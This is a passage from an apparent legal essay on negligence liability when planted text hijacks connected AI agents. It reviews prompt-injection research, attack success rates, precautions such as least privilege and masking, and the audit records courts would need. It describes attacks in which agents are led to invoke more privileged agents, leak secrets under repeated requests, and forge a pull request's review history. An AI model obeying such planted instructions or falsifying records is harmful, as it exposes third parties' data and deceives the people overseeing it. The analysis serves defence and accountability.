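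Research on attacks between agents came later. Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari (2024) with first showing that hostile prompts can copy themselves across connected agents, like a computer virus. In 2025 Ferrag and colleagues catalogued more than 30 attack techniques, including some that work through communication between agents. A florist who uses a chatbot would not read these papers, but a company that sells software for connecting agents should follow research in its field.

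The warnings became more prominent in December 2025. In the NCSC's article of 8 December, David C, a technical director at the agency, recalled that attacks on website databases peaked around 2010, after businesses had built databases into their sites without proper protection. He warned that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if businesses add language models to most applications with as little care. A claimant could cite this as clear notice, but a defendant could cite his statement in the same article that prompt injection "isn't well understood, even by experienced web application developers". That statement would help a small business more than a software vendor, whose job includes understanding prompt injection.

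On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said an agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and ordinary web pages. Fortune (2025) reported the statement the next day, so the warning reached business readers as well as engineers. The warnings from OpenAI and the NCSC are strong evidence that a deployer should have limited an agent's privileges, but weaker evidence that it should have foreseen one agent directing another, because neither organisation described that.

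Others gave similar warnings in 2026. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote in April that planted text is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, gave such a warning at a London security conference in June. OWASP already ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models.

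### How often people plant text

Defendants have better evidence on how often anyone attempts these attacks. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known types of planted instructions. Many of the matches were harmless quotations in research papers and security articles. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that most of the rest came from individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages contained instructions meant to make a visitor's AI assistant delete every file on the computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

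The number of malicious examples of indirect prompt injection rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

A deployer could fairly use these findings to argue that serious attacks were still rare in early 2026. But a 32% increase means little without the starting number. The scan also covered only public web pages, and Google left social media for a later study. An attacker seeking a particular company's records would put the text in a help-desk ticket or an email, which Common Crawl does not collect.

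Even a rare attack can justify precautions under the Learned Hand formula, which weighs the size of the loss as well as its probability. Targeted attacks can also be elaborate. Paul and Nandy cite Brodt, Schneier and colleagues (2026), who divided prompt-injection attacks into seven stages and found at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

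Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The agents had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy devised 14 kinds of attack, wrote 50 versions of each and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

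| Route of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Through documents and other tool results | 43% |
| Through messages between agents | 31% |
| By manipulating the orchestrator so that the harm spreads (cascades) | 28% |
| Through the user's own input | 19% |

The attack most like the two published demonstrations made an agent request work from another agent outside the planned chain, and it succeeded 26% of the time. An attack that requires several steps would succeed less often than any single step. If the 31% rate applies only after the attacker has misled the first agent, and the steps are independent, planted text would succeed against both agents in about 13% of attempts (0.43 × 0.31).

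These rates are likely too high for current systems. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate of the three. They also rewrote attacks that failed in early rounds. But real attackers can keep rewriting too. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies that found attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time.

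Newer models do better. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October for GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 97.13% for resisting instructions in outside content and 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions. If the lower score means that about 2.9% of planted texts work, and each attempt is independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts and a 95% chance in about 100. Filing 100 tickets takes little effort, though a watchful company might notice them.

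In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave an agent 20 scenarios, each solvable with three tools, and planted text in the result of one tool call. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 60% of scenarios when the text was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none after that. "Depth" here means the text's position within one agent's work, not the distance between agents. Most of the decline occurred because the agent finished its task before reaching the planted text. A defendant would be misreading the study by citing it as proof that a second agent is hard to reach.

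The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the planted instruction in the same scenarios, partly because it called fewer tools and partly because it resisted. A deployer that chose a model with a good record on such tests could argue, with some support, that it did not expect an attack to work.

The best laboratory evidence for defendants comes from *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers put three agents in a group chat with a channel for human messages and told one agent to keep a secret. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In the one case where the agent gave it away, the other two did not repeat it. Attempts to make the agents break simpler rules, such as a ban on a certain word, worked between 0% and 40% of the time.

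However, Qiao and colleagues ran each of these tests only three to five times on a small model, Llama 3 8B, and typed the attacks into the chat instead of planting them in a document. In a separate test built with Google's ADK, a coordinating agent passed requests to an agent that held a secret. A single request failed to reveal the secret in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. Another agent, told not to open sensitive files, opened a settings file in two of five trials when simply asked and in all five when the user said the file was harmless.

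*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved as normal users and others as attackers. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study consists of case histories, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

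Small tests cannot measure the risk in a particular business, and they are imprecise even about the system tested. Rashidi's 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, and no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a rate of 16%. Five failures out of five could occur even if the true rate were about 45%. Tests also use invented records and tools, and the testers know how the agents connect, which an outsider may not. A deployed system may have human reviewers who stop the attack, or far more agents and permissions than any test system. The results therefore show mainly that these attacks were known to work, and a court should be cautious about using them to estimate the chance of harm on a given company's platform.

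### Who could plead surprise, and when

Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known when it acted, not by what the attack later revealed. A software company is expected to know more about these dangers than a dentist is. For each danger, the table gives the position of a company that set up its agents after that danger became public.

| What was public | From | Who could still plead surprise |
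|---|---|---|
| Planted text can hijack an application that reads it | 2023 | Small businesses, but not software companies |
| Hostile prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent | 2024 | Most deployers, but not companies that sell platforms for connecting agents |
| Default settings on a commercial platform let one agent bring in a more powerful one | November 2025 | Deployers without security staff, but not ServiceNow or its rivals |
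| A national agency and a leading developer expect the weakness to last | December 2025 | Small businesses that relied on a vendor's assurances, but not companies with their own IT department |
| An agent's comment can start a more privileged agent in a public code repository | August 2026 | Very few businesses that let connected agents read strangers' text |

ServiceNow chose its defaults before AppOmni published its tests, so it can say that nobody had yet shown this attack on its platform. That is a fair defence to a claim that it should have foreseen exactly how one agent would direct another. It is a weaker defence to a claim that the company let an agent use an administrator's privileges while reading text from ordinary users. Google's position is worse, because it could claim surprise only about comments that start other agents, and only until Lisichkin's first report.

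A company that connected its agents in 2024 cannot rely indefinitely on what was known then. Herbosch points out that deciding to use an agent includes deciding to keep using it. Each warning therefore gives the deployer a reason to review its settings. A customer attacked the week after AppOmni's publication could say it had not had time to react, but one attacked a year later would have to explain why it had done nothing.

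A dentist who rents a booking agent has the strongest argument that the attack was unforeseeable. The argument fails if the dentist personally gave the agent access to patients' files, because knowing about the general danger is then enough to make the attack foreseeable.

A defendant that knew planted text was a risk gains little by arguing that the attacker's wording was new. It has a better argument if the attack used a route that nobody had reported, such as a connection the vendor added in an update without telling its customers.

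### What would settle it

To resolve the legal dispute, an appeal court would need to decide how generally a jury should describe the risk when an outsider hijacks an agent. Its ruling would bind only that state's courts, and courts in other states could follow Abungu or keep deciding case by case.

A particular company's knowledge is easier to establish. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately before they publish it, so a vendor may have known about an attack months before the dates in the table. Its correspondence with researchers and its own test results would show when it learned of the attack.

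Evidence about the wider risk is harder to get, because companies do not publish how often strangers plant instructions in their tickets and email. Figures from a few large help desks would be more useful to a court than another scan of the public web. A better experiment would run the whole attack, from planted text to the second agent's harmful act, hundreds of times on a current model with a commercial platform's default settings. If the attack almost never worked and attempts were rare, a small deployer could reasonably say even now that it had not expected one. If the success rate were near the 26% that Paul and Nandy measured for misdirected requests, a vendor that kept those defaults would find it very difficult to say the same.

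## What would reasonable care have required?

A company is not negligent merely because it expected an attack. The claimant must also name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the loss. Arguing that the company should have stopped prompt injection is hopeless, because nobody knows how to do that. The claimant has a much better argument that the company should not have let an agent that was reading strangers' tickets use an administrator's privileges.

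Some precautions make a model less likely to obey planted text, and others limit the damage an agent can do after it has obeyed. Google advises developers who use its toolkit to set fixed limits outside the model instead of depending on the model itself. It describes a rule in the agent's standing instructions, such as a ceiling on refunds, as a soft constraint that prompt injection can bypass.

### Training the model to resist

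Developers usually harden a model through adversarial training, in which an automated tool attacks the model and the developer retrains it to ignore the attacks that worked. A vendor sued after an attack might cite the thousands of attacks in its training set, but that number may be weak evidence of reasonable care.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two published attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool, PISmith, succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection followed planted text in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

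According to the researchers, once a tool that generates training attacks finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick in different words. The model therefore learns to resist thousands of versions of one trick but remains vulnerable to others. An expert witness should therefore ask how many kinds of attack a vendor trained against.

The result is weaker than the headlines about it suggest. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the gap was 19 tasks against 11, and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker agent in two of three further comparisons, but the gaps there were only one or two tasks. Both used a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, for which the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The study compared one training set with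 another, so it did not show that training makes a model worse than leaving it alone.

Training also made the Llama model worse at ordinary work. With no attack present, it completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the method. A system by He and colleagues, which rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of trick, did better. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts per task then succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, and the trained Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary work than the original. A developer that ignores such methods may eventually look careless. But even a 10% failure rate on the hardest tasks is too high for training to be the only protection for an agent that can reach valuable records.

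### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) reports the strongest recent result, which comes from hiding strangers' text from the agent. Before the agent sees a web page, software replaces every part that outsiders can write, such as reviews and comments, with a labelled blank. If the agent needs something from a blank, it asks a second, isolated model, which reads the hidden text and may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list the agent has supplied. An attacker may fool the isolated model, but cannot send the agent an instruction through a yes or no.

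The researchers tried this on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built, using three commercial models. The protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones but cost 5% to 84% more to run. A business that spent $50,000 a year on its agents would pay $2,500 to $42,000 more. In a separate test, none of the planted attacks succeeded.

The guarantee does not stop an attacker from making the isolated model give a wrong answer, so the agent could still pick the wrong item from a list. The method also depends on an honest website owner and correct labels, and a model that did the labelling automatically missed some outsiders' text on two of three popular sites. Agents could not do jobs that depended on a stranger's exact words unless a person approved the text first. Masking would therefore have suited much of the ADK triage agent's work, because it could pick a pull request's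 label from a list. It would have suited the Now Assist agent less well, because an agent can't summarise a ticket from yes-or-no answers.

Other limits are more familiar to security staff. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) collects many of them in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department that answers for it, and only the access its task needs (least privilege). The ADK team did neither when it let the triage agent post through an ordinary collaborator's account.

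Giving each agent its own identity is not enough to prevent fraud. Google describes a design in which each agent signs its database changes with its own key. The signature would show which agent had entered a fraudulent refund, but it would still be valid if planted content had tricked the agent. To stop the refund, the company also needs a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order.

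Singapore's framework advises, as a rule of thumb, that nobody should give an agent wider permissions than their own. The Now Assist agents' permissions met that rule because the person who started them was an administrator. But they violated the principle of least privilege, since summarising a ticket does not require an administrator's access to everyone else's. A company that followed only the rule of thumb would therefore have remained vulnerable to the attack.

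Human approval is the remedy most people think of first. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also warns that reviewers tire, and suggests checking how often they reject requests and how quickly they answer. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be approving without reading. The approval setting can also affect how severe a flaw is. According to Constantin, researchers rated one flaw in Anthropic's browser agent high severity, but critical once the user had let the agent act without asking.

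One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can limit what an agent does on its own. Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its ServiceNow system with an AI ticketing agent. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. A hijacked agent under these limits could not have made a malicious user an administrator, as Costello's test agents did. Dayos treats the actions its agent takes without approval as fully reversible, but a thief who obtains a reset password can copy files, which can't be undone.

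A system can check who originated a request as well as who relayed it. GitHub already offers a simple version. When an automated job posts a comment using the temporary credential that GitHub issues to it, the comment does not start another job. The ADK triage agent used a stored credential for a user account, so this protection did not apply. The check is harder between companies, and IMDA concedes that current identity systems handle chains of delegation badly. A defendant could fairly cite that admission against a claim that it should have traced a request back through several companies' agents.

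The table applies these precautions to the two demonstrations.

| Precaution | Now Assist | ADK repository |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Would have stopped the leak if the agents could open only the tickets they needed | Would have stopped the attack if the triage account could not start other agents |
| Separate identity | Little help without narrower permissions | Effective if the new account lacked collaborator status |
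| Separate teams | Would have kept the two agents apart | No help, because the agents were linked through comments |
| Human approval | Effective if the administrator read the request closely | Uncertain, because a forged history could mislead the maintainer |
| Checking the originator | Effective, because the ticket's author had no right to the record | Effective, because the outsider had no right to start the agent |
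| Masking outsiders' text | Doubtful for summaries | Effective for labelling, less so for written comments |

These are judgements about how each attack worked. Singapore's framework is guidance drawn from companies' experience and does not measure how often each precaution stops an attack. The masking study does measure this, but for single agents on web pages, not for one agent directing another.

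### The Hand formula

A precaution that would have worked may still cost more than it is worth. The Hand formula, from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), weighs a precaution's burden (B) against the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss. Since a precaution rarely removes a risk completely, lawyers and economists now usually compare its cost with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. A company should take the precaution if it costs less than that reduction.

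Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents share one powerful account. Each year there is a 3% chance that planted text will cause a $5,000,000 loss, so the expected loss is $150,000. Giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs, costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected loss to $50,000. The company would spend $20,000 to save an expected $100,000, so leaving out the precaution is negligent.

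Now suppose that having a person approve every action the agents take would cost $60,000 a year in staff time and prevent four attacks in five. If the agents still shared an account, approval would cut the chance from 3% to 0.6% and save $120,000, so it would be worth having. If the agents already had separate identities, it would cut the chance from 1% to 0.2% and save only $40,000, less than its cost. A company that has taken one good precaution can therefore defend its decision not to take another, even one that would have looked essential without the first.

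L must include other people's losses. If the company itself would bear only $800,000 of the $5,000,000, separate identities would save it $16,000 a year, and a manager who looked only at the company's accounts would not pay $20,000 for them. Negligence law is meant to correct this, but does so imperfectly where courts refuse damages for purely financial loss.

The weakness of the calculation is P, the chance of an attack, because nobody has reliable figures for most businesses. If P were a tenth as large, separate identities would save only $10,000 and the company could reasonably do without them. Juries also seldom do the arithmetic. American judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors. English judges weigh similar factors. In Bolton v Stone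 (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent.

### Who could have acted most cheaply?

The American scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Herbosch identifies AI developers in general as that party. With planted content, the party that could avoid the harm most cheaply depends on the precaution.

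Better training costs a model developer very little per user because it has millions of users. But the developer does not know which records a customer's agent can open, and even a well-trained model sometimes fails. Better training makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not limit the loss if one does.

A vendor can control connections between agents more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 customers would each spend $300 of an administrator's time to discover that the platform had grouped their agents and to separate them, for a total of $600,000. If the vendor instead spent $50,000 to ship the agents unconnected, and 500 customers each spent $300 to reconnect them, the total would be $200,000. The vendor is the cheaper avoider here unless nearly every customer wants the connection.

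Tests suggest that the agent that gives instructions needs protecting first. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs in which a planning agent divided up a task and an executing agent carried it out, combining 84 ordinary tasks with 120 malicious ones. Attacks on the planner succeeded more often than attacks on the executor, and the pairs that did their ordinary work best were also easier to attack. On a commercial platform the vendor often supplies the planner, as ServiceNow did with its Orchestrator. However, the attackers in these tests could insert text directly into the agents' messages or standing instructions, which a person filing a ticket cannot do. The results are therefore a better guide to where a safeguard belongs than to how often a real attack would work.

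When the problem is a permission the deployer granted, the deployer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Only the deployer knows whether an agent's job requires access to patients' files. The ADK team could have given its triage agent an account with fewer permissions at almost no cost, and changing the model or GitHub would have cost more.

When two companies are involved, the second can often protect itself by refusing free text. IMDA advises that agents communicate through structured messages with fixed fields. If the supplier's agent accepted only an order number and returned only a delivery date, a hijacked shop agent could not request a list of strangers' addresses. The drug company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, similarly confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own systems by default.

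If the vendor shipped a dangerous default and the deployer granted needless permissions, both were careless, and the jury in a negligence case can divide the loss between them without deciding which could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That comparison matters more to a legislator choosing who should bear strict liability. It may also help a small deployer, which can argue that it reasonably relied on a vendor better placed to remove the danger.

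### Custom and published guidance

Defendants often argue that they followed industry custom. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owner responsible anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts still treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. A deployer whose agents all shared one account could show that its rivals did the same, and the claimant could answer that separate accounts were cheap and available.

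Published guidance works in a similar way. In December 2025 OWASP released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents, with reviewers from NIST, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, among others (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The list includes planted content that changes an agent's goal, insecure messages between agents, and polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Another entry, as summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, covers agents that reuse or leak "inherited credentials or access", which comes close to describing both demonstrations. OWASP also recommends "least agency", meaning a company should give an agent no more independence than its job requires.

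A claimant could use the list to show that specialists knew of the danger and that precautions were available. It would not show that a particular precaution was worth its cost to a particular defendant. Like the earlier public warnings, it would carry more weight against a software company than against a dentist.

Singapore's digital ministry announced IMDA's framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An American jury would probably give foreign guidance less weight than a national standard. The framework's case studies may be more persuasive than its recommendations,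 because they show that companies already separate agents' duties and require approval for risky changes.

Defendants will quote a different passage, in which IMDA says that some risk always remains and each organisation should decide whether it is tolerable. This is sensible advice for a manager, but a company cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers whose records it holds. The court has to decide whether the company left those strangers exposed to unreasonable risk.

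Legislators can make guidance decisive. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence to certain data-breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law covers neither OWASP's list for agents nor the Singapore framework. If a state added one of them, deployers would know much better what they had to do, but victims would bear the loss whenever an attack got past the approved precautions.

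### Supervising a team of agents

A deployer might argue that its agents supervised one another, since the second could have refused a strange request from the first. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such supervision is enough. (This Srinivasan, a Harvard researcher, is not the law student who wrote about dividing a loss.) The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager assigned parts of the work to eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

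One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With the three strongest models, software written by teams caught a smaller share of cases than software written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. Two weaker models had gaps of only about one and five points. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a model's strength did not predict how its teams would behave.

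Transcripts of the sepsis runs showed that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points better than the team. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the news job.

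Neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety document and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work. This complicates Singapore's advice, which includes using agents to monitor other agents. On this evidence, a deployer that only added a second agent as a reviewer would have a weak argument that it had supervised the first.

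The study involved no planted text, so it does not measure resistance to attack, and it covers only Anthropic's models. An agent in charge of safety could also be fooled by text it reads. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody can give one of them authority over the rest. Still, the finding supports the modest claim that a careful deployer should make a particular person responsible for the whole arrangement and not assume that each agent will look beyond its own task.

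### The risk that careful use leaves

In the worked example, giving the agents separate identities still left an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If an attack succeeds despite this precaution, the company has taken reasonable care, so the victims recover nothing from it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Herbosch reports that many scholars already think existing rules are inadequate for AI because models are opaque and unpredictable.

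The economic case for strict liability is about whether the company should use the agents at all. Suppose the company gains $30,000 a year from its agents after paying for separate identities, but the agents cost other people an average of $50,000 a year. The company would keep using them under a negligence rule, but would stop under strict liability because it would have to pay the $50,000.

In principle, the Hand formula can lead to the same answer, because not using the agents is itself a precaution. It would cost the company $30,000 and save $50,000, so carrying on would be negligent. Singapore's framework supports this reasoning, since it advises that some jobs are unsuitable for agents and better left to software that follows fixed steps. In practice, courts seldom call it careless to use a common and lawful technology, and a claimant would find it hard to prove what the company gained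 from using it. Negligence law is therefore likely to allow somewhat more use of risky agents than it should.

This does not prove that strict liability is the better rule. Careful driving also leaves a great deal of risk, yet American courts have generally kept negligence for road accidents, usually with compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, though with qualifications. The remaining risk differs greatly between jobs. An agent that sorts messages into fixed categories can work behind masking, so careful use may leave very little risk. An agent that must read strangers' letters in full and then change customers' records will remain dangerous however carefully a company sets it up. This is another reason to confine any strict liability to agents that combine wide powers with strangers' text.

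### What would settle the standard

Courts are unlikely to set a detailed standard soon. Whether a company took reasonable care is usually a question for the jury, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next. Judges have also learned to be wary of precise rules. In Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman (1927), the US Supreme Court said that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in Pokora v. Wabash Railway, the court limited that rule, partly because getting out of the car may put the driver in more danger. A ruling that every agent needs a particular kind of credential could become outdated just as quickly.

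Insurers may be the first to set a standard of reasonable care. If they refused to cover agents that share accounts, the practice would become rare, and a company that continued it would have trouble arguing that its conduct was reasonable. Legislators could also adopt a list of precautions, as Ohio did for data security, and update it as attacks change.

The most useful evidence would come from testing the precautions against each other. Researchers who measured the success rate of the whole attack on a commercial platform could repeat it with each precaution switched on in turn, and record how much ordinary work failed and how much staff time the precaution took. If narrower permissions stopped nearly every attack with little failed work or staff time, a jury could easily find that a company without them was careless. If only constant human approval worked, a court would have to decide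 whether a small business must pay for it or stop letting agents read strangers' text.

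## What records would a court need?

A claimant who can name the missing precaution still has to prove what happened. Nobody disputes the facts of the two demonstrations, because the researchers recorded each step as they took it. After a real attack, the claimant would start with the damage, such as a leaked ticket, and trace it back through the actions of two programs that belong to other people.

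The best evidence would be an audit record, meaning a stored, time-stamped account of what an agent read, was told, decided and did. The record does not have to be perfect, but the claim depends on a chain of facts, and one gap can defeat it. For example, if nobody can show that the second agent acted on the first agent's request, the first agent's deployer has no reason to pay.

### From the loss back to the planted text

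| Fact to prove | Best record | Usual holder | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss followed from the harmful act | Logs of the system that the agent changed or copied from; payment records | The company that held the data; the victim | The log shows that a file left, but not what the thief did with it |
| The second agent did the act | Each tool call, with its inputs, result and time; the account the agent used and its permissions at that moment | The second agent's deployer; the tool vendor | Several agents share one account |
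| The first agent's request set it off | The message at the handoff, with a reference number that appears in both agents' logs; the full input to the second agent's model | Both deployers; the platform | The message names the agent that relayed the request, not the person behind it |
| The planted text produced that request | The full input to the first agent's model, and its output; the exact versions of the model and settings | The first agent's deployer; the model developer | The log holds only a summary |
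| The first agent read the text | A copy of the text as the agent retrieved it, with its source and the time | The first agent's deployer | The page has changed since |
| A particular person planted it | The posting account, its login records and the text's edit history | The host | An account name does not identify a person |
| A named safeguard was missing | Settings and permissions on the day; each approval, with what the reviewer saw | Deployers; the vendor | Someone has changed the settings since |

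The full input is everything the program passed to the model for one call. A list of the pages an agent visited is a poor substitute for a record of that input, because whoever planted the text can usually delete it from the page later.

An agent's permissions are easy to misidentify. In the ADK repository's later workflows, the file for the agent that fixed issues declared permission to write to the repository's contents. Lisichkin noticed that this declaration governed only the temporary credential that GitHub provides. The agent was using the triage account's stored credential, whose limits outsiders could not see. An expert who read only the file would have testified about the wrong permissions.

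### The false trail in the ADK case

A complete record can still implicate the wrong person. Lisichkin designed an attack that would have left a tidy but false history on the page of a malicious pull request. Ordinarily, a collaborator looks at the code and asks a maintainer to review it. The hijacked agent would have rewritten the collaborator's comment to make it seem that they were satisfied and had asked the automated reviewer for a check. It would then have posted the reviewer's usual acknowledgement and approval, and withdrawn the request for a human review. Lisichkin staged this in a test project, where the finished page looked ready to merge.

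Every entry would have shown a genuine account name. GitHub also labelled the triage agent a collaborator, as it would a person. A court that had only this page might decide that a careless collaborator had approved the code.

Records kept elsewhere would expose the forgery. GitHub keeps a history of edits to comments, and its job logs show what each automated run did. An edit to a collaborator's comment would be very suspicious if it happened while an agent was handling a different pull request from a stranger. But GitHub deletes job logs after 90 days by default, and the malicious code might do its damage after that. The safest log is one that the agent cannot change with its own credentials.

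### What ordinary logs leave out

Most agent software keeps logs, but usually for debugging. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that had produced a false report for a user. The log listed the task, the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model's provider. An analyst could infer from the log that someone had probably poisoned the agent's document store, but could not tell which of hundreds of documents to remove. The program's code contained 1,518 places where the bad content might have entered.

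Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrowed such lists to the right place in the code in all eight incidents they tried. Identifying the document still requires a log of what passed through that place. The tool also covers only programs whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it would not cover an agent that chooses its next step while running. Developers often leave the crucial entry out of the log because they did not foresee the attack, or switch off full logging because it slows the program or stores private data.

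Failures are harder to trace when logs omit the agents' inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and tested whether AI tools could find the step that caused each failure. The tools found the right step 30% of the time with complete logs, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Chen and colleagues also re-examined 184 failures from an older collection that recorded only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably say what had gone wrong.

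### How well AI tools find the cause

Reading such logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling those 184 failures. They looked for the "decisive error" in each, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed with each other. The best AI method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

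Newer tests have given mixed results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same collection. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on failures that people had already labelled. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the only tool in this group that specifically traces planted text.

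| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Duan and colleagues, errors inserted on purpose | – | 91% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures | – | 27% |
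| Yao and colleagues, planted text | – | 94% (where the text entered) |

The two results from Duan and colleagues show how much a test on artificial errors can overstate a tool's accuracy. AgentTracer's 94% calls for similar caution, because Yao and colleagues built the test by mixing successful attacks from two research collections with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Planted text may still be easier to trace than an ordinary mistake, since it makes the agent do things its user never asked for. AgentTracer starts from an action that somebody has already identified as harmful, and it needs a log that includes the agent's reasoning and that the attacker could not alter.

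AgentTracer works back from the harmful action to the nearest user request and identifies which actions depart from it. When one agent directs another, the nearest request in the second agent's log may be the first agent's message, which already contains the attacker's instruction. The harmful action would then appear to follow the request. An investigator would also have to trace the first agent's log, which may belong to another company.

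The low scores matter less in court than they might seem to, because these tests require a single culprit. Chen and colleagues assign the decisive error to a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake. A court can hold both parties liable, so a claimant does not need software to decide which was more at fault.

### Repeating the run

The natural test of factual cause is to run the agent again without the planted text. This requires the same model, the same settings and the full input, as well as many attempts, because a model's responses vary.

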